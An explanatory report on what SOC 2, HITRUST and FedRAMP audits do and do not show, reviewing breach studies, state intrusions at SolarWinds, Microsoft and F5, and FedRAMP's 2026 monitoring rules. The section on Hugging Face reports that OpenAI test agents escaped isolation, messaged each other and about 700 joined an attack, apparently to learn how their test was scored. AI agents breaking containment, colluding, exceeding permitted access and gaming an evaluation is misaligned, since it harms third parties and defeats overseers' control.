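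A reviewer who opens a single SOC 2 file can't see that 50 other clients received the same one. AICPA told reviewers in May that one file is often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). It said reviewers should find out how the firm uses compliance software, whether its timelines are reasonable and whether it tailors its work to each client. If they see warning signs, they may select several audits, often about five, from different partners, and compare the reports with each other and with the previous year's, looking for identical risk assessments, control designs, sample sizes and tests.

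Honest auditors can arrive at identical sample sizes because they use the same tables, but it is much harder to explain why a payroll company and a maker of medical software, for example, would have identical risk assessments.

Comparing five reports works well against a firm that copies everything. But if only a fifth of a large firm's reports are copies of one template, a reviewer who picks five at random has about a 26% chance of drawing at least two copies, the minimum needed to notice that they match. If half are copies, the chance is about 81%.

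AICPA also planned to contact review teams early, from 1 June, when the firm under review does SOC 2 work. Since the mid-2010s, an expert has also checked the reviewer's conclusions in some cases.

Peer review has other limits. The firm under review generally chooses and pays its reviewer, so the reviewer has the same conflict of interest as the auditor. Reviewers look at finished work, which customers may have relied on for a year or more. Firms that never enrolled aren't reviewed. Pawlicki said that accountants who sign fraudulent reports outside the system are breaking state law, but a state board has to learn about them before it can act. The PCAOB also inspects auditors of US listed companies, and some proposals for AI audits include a similar supervisor, but the PCAOB doesn't inspect SOC 2 work.

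Peer reviewers mainly check whether the auditor followed the standards. They don't try to break into the client's systems, and the standards don't require the auditor to try either.

### Edelman's study of website seals

The client-pays model can make a certificate worse than uninformative. Under adverse selection, the people who most want a deal are the ones the other side should most want to avoid, as when bad drivers buy the most car insurance. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether this happened with the privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors.

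Let P(seal | good) be the share of trustworthy sites that hold a seal, and P(seal | bad) the share of untrustworthy sites that do. By Bayes' rule, seeing a seal should raise a visitor's trust only if

P(seal | good) > P(seal | bad).

Edelman identified bad sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites. The software entered a new email address in each web form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Edelman combined the results with the member lists of two seal providers, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, for about half a million of the most visited sites.

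| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

About 0.38% of bad sites held TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.17% of good ones, so a visitor who saw it should have become more suspicious. The gap remained statistically significant after Edelman controlled for traffic and type of site, and it also remained among sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests. TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' own assessments. It reported revoking only two certifications in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require a change.

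BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in more detail, and its members look better than average, but the evidence is weak. If they had been no better than other sites, there would still have been three or fewer bad ones among them about 7% of the time. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate for the BBBOnLine seal was negative, though not statistically significant.

TRUSTe replied that Edelman had not explained his assumptions, and that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. It also said that some of the bad sites he named had left its programme. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe is right that junk mail and spyware are imperfect measures of whether a site follows its privacy policy, but they probably come closer to measuring what visitors thought the seal promised.

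Both providers charged the sites they certified, up to about $7,000 or $8,000 a year, so payment by the client doesn't by itself produce a bad certificate. But BBBOnLine, the stricter provider, had issued only 631 privacy seals and had a backlog of applicants. It later stopped accepting new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

SOC 2 auditors gather far more evidence than TRUSTe did, so Edelman's numbers don't apply to SOC 2. Customers also demand SOC 2 reports from good and bad suppliers alike. The more likely risk is that companies with weak controls will seek out undemanding audit firms, which would make the audit firm's name more informative than the report's existence.

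### Which problems better audits would cure

If the allegations against Delve are true, its customers' reports were almost worthless as evidence even that controls existed, the most basic claim an audit makes. A competent, independent auditor would fix that, for example by asking who attended the board meeting recorded in the minutes, or by noticing that a company's penetration test was only a scan. Better audits would also fix the problems of copying risk assessments and relying too heavily on inquiry.

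An honest audit can still be the cheapest one the standards allow. The client can choose a narrow scope and a three-month period, and the auditor can use the smallest acceptable samples and skip any attempt to break in. A peer reviewer would have no reason to call this audit nonconforming. It might help if a supplier's largest customers hired the auditor together, because they could insist on a wider scope and pay for an attempted break-in.

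More money and an excellent auditor would not remove every limit of an audit if its job were still to test controls. The company whose customer records were stolen through a backup account had five working controls. An auditor with twice the budget could have confirmed all five more thoroughly without checking whether a thief could reach the records.

The Mercor lawsuit may raise the same issue. According to Captain Compliance, Delve had handled SOC 2 and ISO 27001 compliance for LiteLLM, which makes software that connects applications to AI models. Captain Compliance also reports that attackers reached Mercor through two poisoned versions of that software, which were online for about 40 minutes. To hold Delve responsible for the theft, the plaintiffs would presumably have to show both that its compliance work was bad and that better work would have stopped the attackers.

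## Do audited organisations withstand attackers better?

Like the Mercor plaintiffs, researchers who ask whether audits prevent breaches can't see how a breached company would have fared with a better audit. They also can't simply compare companies that commission audits with those that don't, because the two groups differ in many other ways. And they know only about breaches that were detected and made public.

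SOC 2 is especially hard to study because the reports are confidential and no central body collects them. For *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits*, Schoenfeld gathered reports by hand and found that about 29% of S&P 500 companies have some kind of SOC audit. Those companies pay about $900,000 a year more in audit-related fees. Schoenfeld argues that if managers choose rationally, the audits must be worth at least what they cost. That seems fair, but the benefit could come entirely from sales to customers who demand a report.

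### The best evidence that auditing helps

The strongest evidence is about audits of financial statements. Auditors of US listed companies must test the IT controls behind the accounts, such as limits on who can log in and change records, and the same controls often protect other data. Liu (2023) examined in *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches* whether better auditing of this kind leads to fewer breaches.

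Companies with large audit firms had fewer breaches, but a company that pays for a good auditor may also pay for good security. To address this, Liu used the PCAOB's inspections of auditors, which began in different years for different audit firms. Earlier research had found that these inspections improve audits, so a client's audit probably improved without the client changing auditors. Liu compared the change in breaches among clients of inspected firms with the change among clients of firms that the PCAOB had not yet inspected. If breaches in the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the difference between the changes is the effect of the inspections.

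The yearly chance of a breach fell by 0.4 percentage points, or about 20% of the average. The drop was statistically significant only at the 10% level, meaning that if inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large up to one time in ten. Liu also found that after one client of an audit firm suffered a breach, the firm's other clients became less likely to have one, though this effect took at least two years to appear. Liu (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in the version published in *Management Science*, using inspections that found faults in how auditors tested IT controls.

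Better auditing probably reduces breaches. But every company in the study already had an audit, and the improvement came from PCAOB inspections, which don't cover SOC 2 work.

Hacking and malware by outsiders accounted for 25% of the breaches. The others included lost laptops, discarded paper records, files sent to the wrong person and theft by insiders. An auditor who gets a company to handle data more carefully can prevent many of these without making the company much harder to hack. Liu found a slightly larger reduction in breaches that didn't involve hacking, but the comparison is uncertain because there were also more of them.

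Liu used a public list of breaches, which included 1,214 at 524 listed companies. If better auditing helps companies notice intruders, it will add breaches to the list, and the estimate will understate the true effect. If companies disclose fewer small breaches over time, the estimate may be too high.

### HITRUST's breach rate

HITRUST's *Trust Report 2026* (2026) states that 99.62% of the environments HITRUST had certified reported no breach in 2025. It contrasts this with surveys in which at least 40% of companies had suffered a breach. HITRUST runs its own security certification scheme, and about a quarter of its certificates are in healthcare. Outside assessors do the testing, but HITRUST reviews every assessment and issues every certificate.

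HITRUST's breach rate and the survey figures measure different things, so comparing them does not show that certified environments have about a hundredth of the usual risk. One survey found that 43% of British businesses had experienced a "breach or attack" in a year, which includes attacks that failed. Another asked American security managers whether their company had experienced a breach, apparently without a time limit. Both surveys cover the whole company, while HITRUST counts only breaches inside the certified environment, so a theft through another of the company's systems would not change its rate.

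Liu's data are a closer comparison because they also consist of breaches that became known. About 1.2% of the listed companies in that sample had a breach in a given year. HITRUST's average over four years is 0.56%, so the gap shrinks from a factor of about 100 to about two. The comparison is still rough, because Liu's data end in 2016 and a whole listed company has more places to lose data than one certified environment.

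HITRUST's 0.56% figure appears to be an average annual breach rate, although HITRUST describes it as the share of certified environments that reported a breach over the prior four years. The yearly rates were 0.64%, 0.64%, 0.59% and 0.38%, which average 0.56%. An environment that stayed certified throughout and faced those risks independently each year would have about a 2.2% chance of a reported breach over the four years.

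HITRUST learns of breaches in three ways. Certified organisations must report any breach they identify, assessors ask about breaches one year into HITRUST's most extensive certificate (the r2), and HITRUST searches public sources. All three miss intrusions that nobody has noticed. Selection is a problem too, because an organisation that volunteers for a demanding scheme and passes probably had fairly good security already. HITRUST also makes its money from certification.

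HITRUST adds that none of the 50 largest healthcare breaches reported to the US government in 2025 occurred in an environment it had certified. The strength of this evidence depends on how common the certificates are. If certification had no effect and 2% of the organisations that could have been on the list were certified, there would be a 36% chance that none of the 50 were certified. If 10% were certified, the chance would be about 0.5%.

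These figures are still useful. Nobody can produce an equivalent for SOC 2, and ransomware attacks are hard to overlook, so if they were happening regularly inside certified environments, HITRUST would probably hear about it.

The figures are weaker evidence about skilled intruders. HITRUST says its two larger assessments cover every technique that defenders can mitigate in MITRE ATT&CK, a well-known public catalogue of attack techniques. To cover a technique, an assessment needs a requirement that addresses it, but that requirement may not stop a particular attacker. Certified organisations also don't meet every requirement. In 2025, 65% of r2 assessments led to at least one corrective action plan for a control that needed fixing. Across all HITRUST assessments, the periodic review of accounts led to more of these plans than any other requirement.

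### Do the controls themselves help?

A SOC 2 audit mostly establishes that controls exist and operate. If those controls reduce successful attacks, the audit gives a customer useful information even when nobody has studied the audit itself.

*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, used a mandatory official survey of Israeli firms. Among the 993 firms that knew of security guidance the government had issued in 2017, those with more controls reported more incidents. Firms often buy security after an attack, and attractive targets buy more of it, so this doesn't mean that controls attract attackers.

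To deal with this, the researchers needed something that affected incidents only by changing how many controls a firm had. They used whether the firm said it had fully implemented the guidance. With this adjustment, the relationship between controls and incidents reversed. For large firms with high revenue, online sales and cloud services, adopting six basic controls cut the estimated chance of an incident in a year from 80% to 42%. The six were strong passwords, up-to-date systems, a second login factor, malware detection, supported software and encryption.

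That effect is large but very uncertain. The p-value was 0.09, and the reported standard error implies a 95% range from a fall of 81 percentage points to a rise of five. The adjustment is also debatable. The researchers treat implementing the guidance as a sign of vigilance and argue that vigilance reduces incidents only through the controls. But a vigilant firm may also have more careful staff, in which case the estimate attributes some of their effect to the controls. The researchers point to a possible error in the other direction, since some firms may have implemented the guidance because of an attack, which would make the controls look less effective than they are.

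The firms reported their own controls and incidents, and an "incident" was any attack they had to handle, successful or not. Only about a tenth of the firms that handled one reported harm. The study is therefore better evidence of how often firms have to handle attacks than of how often attacks succeed.

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies that linked security controls to real incidents, including an earlier version of the Israeli study. Eleven came from industry, mostly insurers and security companies, and seven from academics. Reducing the attack surface, which is everything an outsider can reach, had the strongest link to fewer incidents, followed by patching quickly. One broker found that organisations that hardened their systems were 5.58 times less likely to make an insurance claim.

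Studies of individual accounts found that a second login factor prevented 99% of compromises at Microsoft and, when it used a person's device, 94% of phishing attacks at Google. Yet in the broker's study of whole organisations, it came last of 11 controls, with a factor of only 1.44. Woods and Seymour suggest that organisations roll it out inconsistently, or that the broker's clients face more capable attackers. Both explanations are plausible. An organisation that protects all but three of its 10,000 accounts would fit the first.

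Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has it, but audits mostly reduce implementation to a pass or a fail. A company that promises to install critical patches within 30 days and one that promises to do so within seven would receive the same audit opinion if both kept their promises, although the evidence suggests that the faster one is safer.

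Most of the 18 studies show only correlation. Researchers also tended to study what they could measure from outside, such as exposed servers, so they learned less about internal controls. Woods and Seymour were affiliated with Coalition, an insurer whose data appear in the review, though their main advice is to patch and configure systems carefully, which is hard to sell as a product.

### Hospitals and electricity grids

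The few studies of compliance and certification give mixed results. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) used data from 243 American hospitals to estimate how security and compliance affected each other. Among hospitals with mature security operations, a breach reduced compliance, but compliance had no effect on actual security. The study measured compliance as the hospitals perceived it, which may differ from what an outside auditor would find.

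American hospitals could also attest that they met federal standards for the "meaningful use" of electronic health records, which included protecting patients' data. Research matched attesting hospitals with similar ones and compared how their breaches changed. It found fewer breaches by outsiders soon after attestation, but no further improvement the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and later fell. Malicious breaches by insiders were not linked to attestation.

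Øyvind Toftegaard studied ISO 27001 certification among Norwegian electricity grid operators. According to his summary on NTNU's *Øyvind Anders Arntzen Toftegaard* page, certification had a significant positive effect on the technical security of small operators. The result was inconclusive for medium-sized operators and pointed to a negative effect for large ones. It would be rash to generalise from this to software companies, because technical security is only an intermediate measure of resistance to attackers and Norway has a limited number of grid operators.

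The grid study and the 2013 hospital study are both compatible with the idea that a standard gives a weak organisation a list of basic things to fix, while a strong organisation may already do those things and spend its time on paperwork. If so, audits help least at strong organisations, the kind a state would most want to steal from.

### Which attackers these data describe

The breaches and incidents in these studies are mostly accidents and crimes committed for money. Researchers can only count incidents that come to light, for example through a lost laptop, an insurance claim, a survey response or a notice to customers. Criminals often reveal themselves by demanding a ransom, and HITRUST cites Verizon's yearly study of breaches, which found ransomware in 44% of them. Spies try to stay hidden, so their breaches are less likely to be counted.

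Public breach notices rarely help to show whether audited organisations withstand attackers better. According to *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace for Record* (2026), from the US non-profit Identity Theft Resource Center, only 24% of American breach notices in the first half of 2026 described how the attack happened, the lowest share the centre had recorded.

Suppose, as an invented example, that in one year criminals breach ten of every 1,000 uncertified companies and five of every 1,000 certified ones. States breach four of every 1,000 in both groups, but only one of those four breaches is discovered. A researcher would count 11 breaches among the uncertified companies and six among the certified ones, and could correctly report that certified companies had 45% fewer known breaches. With only one known state breach in each group, the researcher could not tell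 that certification had done nothing against states.

A study of Google accounts in the review by Woods and Seymour offers rare evidence that protection weakens as attackers become more determined. Device-based second factors stopped 94% of phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted ones. Many of the targeted attackers were probably far less capable than an intelligence service.

### SolarWinds, Microsoft and F5

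Statistics on state attackers are poor, so much of the evidence has to come from individual cases. SolarWinds, Microsoft and F5, whose products many other organisations use, have all suffered well-documented intrusions by states. The US government attributed the SolarWinds intrusion to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, which later entered Microsoft through a test account. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, linked a separate intrusion at Microsoft to China. F5 described its intruder only as a nation-state actor.

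| Intrusion | What the attackers reached | Time before discovery | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, disclosed December 2020 | The system that builds its Orion network-management software | About 15 months | FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim |
| Microsoft, 2023, by the group called Storm-0558 | A key for signing login tokens, then customers' email | About a month from the start of the known email theft | The US State Department, a customer |
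| F5, disclosed October 2025 | Source code and details of unfixed flaws in its BIG-IP network products | At least a year, according to press reports | F5 learned of it in August 2025 but didn't explain how |

#### SolarWinds

The attackers changed Orion's code while SolarWinds' build system was compiling it. The company then signed the result and sent it to customers as an ordinary update. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, and the attackers picked a much smaller number to explore further.

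SolarWinds was a listed company, so it had at least the kind of financial audit that Liu studied. Its system for building network software had little to do with its accounts, so a financial auditor would have had no obvious reason to examine it.

A SOC 2 audit of the build system might well have missed the problem too. Auditors usually test software changes by checking that each change in a sample has a request, an approval and a test. The malicious change never entered the stored source code, so it had no request to sample, and every change in a sample of 25 could have been in order. To find it, someone would have had to build the same software separately and compare the results. Standard audit procedures don't call for that, and SolarWinds began doing it after the attack.

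An auditor might have found other weaknesses at SolarWinds. In October 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused SolarWinds and its security chief of overstating the company's security and ignoring "repeated red flags", according to The Hacker News' *Security Tools Alone Don't Protect You* (2025). The SEC and the defendants jointly asked the court to dismiss the case in November 2025, so the allegations never went to trial.

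#### Storm-0558

Microsoft's business cloud is among the most audited systems in the world, with SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 certificates and FedRAMP authorisation. The hacking group Storm-0558 got past all of its login controls by forging the tokens that prove a user has already logged in. It signed them with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts, and a separate flaw meant that Microsoft's business email accepted them. The group read the email of senior US officials, among others.

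An ordinary audit could have caught part of this, but only if it covered the consumer login system. Auditors commonly check whether a company replaces its keys on schedule, and a list of keys with their creation dates would have shown one that was seven years old. Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer keys by hand in 2021, after an outage, and had no automatic system to do it.

The flaw in the email service is different because the documents might correctly say that the service checks every token's signature. To find the flaw, someone would have had to sign a token with the wrong key and see whether the service accepted it. A penetration tester might do this, but an auditor of controls normally doesn't.

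According to the Board, Microsoft never established how the group obtained the key, so it is unclear whether auditing that step would have helped. Although Microsoft had passed demanding audits, the Board noted that the company lacked controls that other cloud providers had, and concluded that the intrusion was preventable.

The State Department noticed the theft because it paid for more detailed logs than many customers had, and its staff had written their own alert for unusual mailbox access.

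#### F5

F5 makes equipment that directs and protects internet traffic for large organisations. It said attackers had kept long-term access to some of its systems, including the one where it develops BIG-IP. They took some source code and information about flaws that F5 was still fixing, which could help a state attack F5's customers. F5 found no evidence that they had altered its software.

F5 has promoted SOC 2 and ISO 27001 compliance for its cloud services, and it said it had no evidence that the attackers had reached them. The audited part of the company may therefore have been unaffected. But a customer who owned a BIG-IP device and was reassured by the cloud certificates would have been relying on audits of a different system.

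Audits also encourage companies to keep the kind of information the attackers wanted. An auditor will normally ask for a list of known flaws, with an owner and a deadline for each. Companies have good reasons to keep such a list, but checking that staff are working through it and that the right employees have access doesn't show whether an intruder with one of those employees' logins could copy it.

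### Hugging Face and OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 an attacker that fits neither category broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for many developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that a group of its own AI agents had probably carried it out between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, which investigated afterwards, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

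Hugging Face's documentation describes the company as SOC 2 Type 2 certified. If that is accurate, an auditor had concluded that its controls worked over some period, and the agents still got in. The break-in counts against reading the auditor's report as a promise that attackers will fail. It is weak evidence about the audit's quality, because outsiders can't compare the audit's scope with the systems the agents entered.

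OpenAI's controls are at least as relevant, since the isolation of its test environment failed and let the agents reach Hugging Face. The period covered by OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report ended on 30 June, 11 days before the attack, and the company's public list of audited products doesn't mention test environments for unreleased models. Hugging Face may never have been a customer with a reason to ask for that report. The attack took three days, less than the time between most audit procedures, such as quarterly access reviews.

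### Why the cases can't give a rate

These three cases are weak evidence that audits fail against states, because nearly every large supplier has some kind of security audit. Suppose that 95% of them do. If audits did nothing against states, there would be an 86% chance that three randomly chosen victims had all been audited. If audits halved the risk, about 90% of victims would still be audited companies, and the chance would be 74%.

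Calculating a success rate would also require data on failed attacks. States don't announce their failures, and a company that repels an intelligence service may record only a blocked login. The record of successes is incomplete too, because F5's intruder apparently went unnoticed for a year or more and other intruders may still be undetected. These gaps bias the rate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is bigger. CISA's red-team exercises avoid this problem because the testers know when they fail, but five published exercises are too few to give a reliable rate, and government testers differ from a foreign intelligence service.

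State attackers broke into some very capable companies despite their audits and certificates. In the two cases where the method is reasonably well known, the attack depended on at least one step that auditors don't normally test. The better studies suggest that basic controls and more careful auditing each reduce incidents involving ordinary criminals, perhaps by a fifth and perhaps by much more, though the estimates are imprecise and most don't concern SOC 2. A hospital choosing between two billing companies therefore has some reason to prefer the one with a good audit. But an AI developer can't learn from these studies whether a state could copy its weights, because they include almost no state attackers.

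## How does FedRAMP check a service between assessments?

FedRAMP uses continuous monitoring, in which cloud providers keep checking their services between full assessments and report the results to the federal agencies that use them. This is meant to avoid a problem with yearly SOC 2 reports, which can leave customers depending on tests that are more than a year old. FedRAMP rewrote its rules in 2026, and the part that governs continuous monitoring becomes mandatory on 7 December.

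### Who does what

The cloud provider does most of the work. It runs the service, looks for weaknesses, fixes them and reports to its agency customers.

An independent assessor, usually a private firm that FedRAMP recognises, tests the provider's security before certification and at intervals afterwards. The provider hires and pays this firm, which creates the same conflict of interest as in a SOC 2 audit.

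Each agency decides whether to use the service for its own data. The agency is supposed to read the provider's reports and reconsider if the risk grows too high.

The FedRAMP office, part of the General Services Administration (GSA), writes the rules, reviews the evidence, and grants or revokes certification. GSA told ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, that FedRAMP's role is to give agencies enough information to make their own decisions about a service, "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough".

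ProPublica reported in 2026 that the FedRAMP office had about two dozen employees and a yearly budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. That is roughly $15,000 for each of the approximately 660 certified services, which would not pay for much independent testing.

FedRAMP itself checks every provider once a quarter by sending a message to the provider's security inbox and seeing whether anyone answers. FedRAMP's *Testing Readiness* (2026) reports a response rate of 80% for an earlier test. In July, in the first test with immediate consequences for failing, 652 services (99%) responded, and FedRAMP (2026) began steps to revoke the certification of the ten that didn't. The test is useful because the government needs to be able to reach every provider in an emergency, but it doesn't measure how secure a service is.

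### The established route, Rev5

Rev5 takes its name from the fifth revision of the government's catalogue of security controls. Between assessments, Rev5 providers have traditionally scanned their systems every month for known software flaws. They also keep a list of open weaknesses, called a plan of action and milestones (POA&M), with a date for fixing each one. RegScale, which sells compliance software, describes 30 days as the usual time for fixing high-risk flaws. Once a year, an independent assessor retests some of the controls and runs a penetration test. The baselines for more sensitive services also include a red-team exercise.

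In a notice of 16 June, FedRAMP (2026) called the monthly scanning process "insufficient". From 7 December, Rev5 providers must follow the same vulnerability rules as everyone else, and reports in a new format will replace the POA&M. FedRAMP tells providers to warn their agencies before they switch (*How should cloud service providers transition from the traditional POA&M process*).

The new vulnerability rules don't replace the yearly assessment. The status of red-team exercises is less clear. The rules list penetration testing as one technique for finding weaknesses but don't mention red teams, although an October update cites the catalogue's red-team control as related. In March, FedRAMP also consulted on changes to the family of Rev5 controls that includes the red-team control. A provider could therefore follow the new vulnerability rules without facing a red team, unless its baseline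 still requires one.

FedRAMP is phasing out Rev5. It will stop accepting new Rev5 applications after 11 June 2027, according to its *Important Dates for the Consolidated Rules for 2026*. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects existing Rev5 certifications to end by the close of 2028, according to its alert *Time for a Change* (2026). On 1 December 2026, FedRAMP announced plans to close out all remaining Rev5 certifications.

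### The newer route, 20x

FedRAMP began 20x as a pilot in 2025 and opened it to all providers in the summer of 2026. A Rev5 provider mostly writes an account of how it meets each control. A 20x provider has to show that it achieves a set of outcomes called Key Security Indicators. The pilot version, in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2025), asks providers, among other things, to:

- require a second login factor that is hard to phish from every user;
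- secure the accounts that programs use;
- limit how far an intruder can move after breaking into one system;
- generate an inventory of all systems automatically, from authoritative sources;
- keep reviewing whether executives support the security goals.

Securing programs' accounts and limiting an intruder's movement would both have hindered the thief who used the backup account in the earlier example.

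For each indicator, the provider writes down its goal with clear pass/fail criteria, the systems or people the indicator covers, and the method and frequency of its checks. The provider must then keep checking, automatically where possible. FedRAMP calls this persistent validation.

Suppose a provider wants all 10,000 of its users to have a second factor. Every three days, a program retrieves a list of users and their login methods from the login system. If three accounts lack a second factor, the check fails. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* requires the provider to treat that failure as a vulnerability, just as it would a software flaw, and to evaluate, address and report it. If the program crashes and the check doesn't run, that also counts as a vulnerability.

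If a SOC 2 auditor found the same three accounts, the failure rate would be far below any tolerable rate. Under FedRAMP 20x, a tolerable rate exists only if the provider writes one into its pass/fail criteria.

The pilot rules also change the assessor's job. Assessors are to examine the provider's checking processes, including whether those processes cover every listed system. They may not rely on screenshots or other static evidence, except to judge the process that produces it. They also may not recommend for or against certification, so a provider can't shop around for a favourable opinion.

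Assessors still judge whether the processes achieve the "desired security outcome documented by the provider". This resembles SOC 2, where the target comes from the organisation's own commitments. The indicators are the same for every provider, though, and FedRAMP makes the final decision.

Few services have completed the full process so far. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, reports that around the start of November the AI search company Perplexity earned the first full certification at the level most agencies use. OpenAI's ChatGPT held a pilot certification at that level, and nearly 100 products, including some from Anthropic, had begun the process.

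### The Consolidated Rules for 2026

FedRAMP's Consolidated Rules, released on 24 June 2026, cover both routes and sort services into four classes. Class A is a new entry level, and Classes B, C and D roughly match the old low, moderate and high impact levels.

The main rules on monitoring are in FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026). They set the longest time a provider may go without confirming that its machine-based resources, such as servers, are in the state they should be:

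| Class | 20x | Rev5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 month (should) | No rule |
| B | 7 days (must) | 1 month (should) |
| C | 3 days (must) | 1 month (must) |
| D | Not yet set | 1 month (must) |

In Classes B to D, FedRAMP allows up to three months between checks of people, procedures and anything else that a machine can't check. FedRAMP has said it wants older Rev5 certifications to provide "a balanced level of automated assurance" compared with 20x, but a Class C service under Rev5 can still go about ten times as long between checks as one under 20x.

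The difference between "must" and "should" matters because a provider can usually depart from a "should" if it has a good reason. The repair times are all "should". The provider rates how badly a flaw could affect agencies, with 5 as the worst rating, and judges whether attackers are likely to be able to exploit it. For flaws rated 5, the rules give these times:

| Class | Likely exploitable, reachable from the internet | Likely exploitable, not reachable from the internet | Not likely exploitable |
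|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 days | 8 days | 32 days |
| C | 2 days | 4 days | 16 days |
| D | 12 hours | 1 day | 8 days |

These times are less strict than they look. The clock starts when the provider has evaluated the flaw, which may be some time after the flaw became public. The provider can also meet the target with a partial fix that lowers the flaw's rating from 5 to 4, without removing it entirely.

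Providers get much longer to address lower-rated flaws. In Class C, a flaw rated 3 can wait 32 days if attackers could probably exploit it, but not from the internet. A flaw rated 2 can wait 192 days if they probably couldn't exploit it. Yet CISA's red teams usually got in by combining several lesser weaknesses. Someone might reasonably give a low rating to a password left in a settings file if they hadn't noticed which account it opened.

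CISA publishes a catalogue of flaws that it knows attackers are already using. Providers should also fix these by the dates it lists, even if they have already blocked the attack in some other way.

Providers may check a sample of "effectively identical" resources, unless sampling would make the checks less efficient or effective. Suppose a provider creates 400 servers from one template and checks a random 20 of them every three days. An engineer then changes one server by hand, so it no longer matches the others, but the provider doesn't know that. Each round has a 5% chance of including that server, so the provider would need 14 rounds, or about six weeks, for an even chance of finding it. For Class C, the rules also recommend a check at least every 14 days for everything that is likely to change and a monthly check for everything else. A provider that checked every server on this schedule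 would find the change sooner.

FedRAMP originally planned to make the vulnerability rules mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. On 10 June 2026 CISA ordered federal agencies to fix flaws according to how exposed and dangerous they are, and FedRAMP brought its deadline forward to 7 December 2026. Providers that miss the new deadline can keep their certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective action plan, with notice to every agency. FedRAMP says it will then revoke the certification of any service that isn't following the rules.

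FedRAMP has edited the rules several times since June without changing the repair times or deadlines. The October edits to *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), for example, only updated the references to the government's catalogue. Class D may see a bigger change, since FedRAMP published proposed requirements for a 20x pilot at that level on 15 October.

### What this improves over a yearly report

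The most obvious improvement is faster detection of mistakes. In the earlier timeline of a SOC 2 report, an engineer switched off contractors' second login factor almost four months before the break-in. A Class C provider on the 20x route would have to check its login settings every three days, so it should notice the mistake long before the break-in, if the check covers contractors.

Faster repairs would help too. The thief in the backup example got in through a web server flaw that had been public for ten days. A Class C provider that checked the server every three days and met the two-day target would fix the flaw in about five days, plus evaluation time. The thief would probably have had to find another way in.

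The new rules also cover more kinds of weakness. FedRAMP notes that its older guidance "generally focused only on CVE-type vulnerabilities", meaning flaws in a public catalogue of software bugs. That catalogue does not list a server that anyone can log in to because of a bad setting. Providers now also have to look for bad settings and failed processes, and even an out-of-date description of a control counts as a vulnerability.

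FedRAMP's 2026 rules cut the time for reporting some security incidents to as little as 15 minutes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), so agencies should hear about problems sooner. FedScoop reports that providers must also use automation to keep their certification documents up to date as the service changes.

Some providers have complained that they lack the resources to fix exploitable flaws within days. Pete Waterman, FedRAMP's director, replied that such companies shouldn't sell to federal agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026). He was speaking after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in a three-day attack. Of the repair targets for flaws rated 5, only the two-day target in Class C and the 12-hour and one-day targets in Class D are shorter than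 three days.

### What the checks still measure

Most of these checks look for weaknesses that someone already knows how to recognise or test whether the service matches its documented state. An intruder who logs in with a current employee's stolen password may not change the result of either kind of check. An automated check could also have confirmed that Microsoft's email service verified the signature on every login token while Storm-0558 was forging tokens with a key the service should not have accepted.

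The rules encourage techniques that can find new weaknesses, such as penetration tests and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws). But they list these as examples of "appropriate techniques" and set no minimum frequency or skill level, so a provider could choose mostly automated checks, which are cheaper to repeat.

*FedRAMP NTC-0014*, by the assessment firm Coalfire, reports that critics worry providers will race to meet the automation and reporting requirements without materially improving their security. It is too early to tell whether they are right. In November 2026, Doubleday's *FedRAMP pushes new cyber vulnerability rules to keep pace with AI* described providers as still "scrambling" to adopt the rules.

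The checks also depend on the provider's honesty. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee who allegedly hid a cloud platform's deficiencies from its assessors and told others to conceal its true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Accenture, which was not charged, said it had reported the matter to the government. Automated checks would make such deception harder, because an assessor could examine the program that runs them and its records, but the provider still writes the program and decides what it checks.

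### How FedRAMP reviewed Microsoft's GCC High

Continuous monitoring works only if someone acts on the results, and FedRAMP's record with large providers is mixed. According to ProPublica, GAO found around 2020 that agencies' own reviews of cloud services were sometimes poor. FedRAMP had authorised many of these services despite missing details. It then began to examine new applications more closely.

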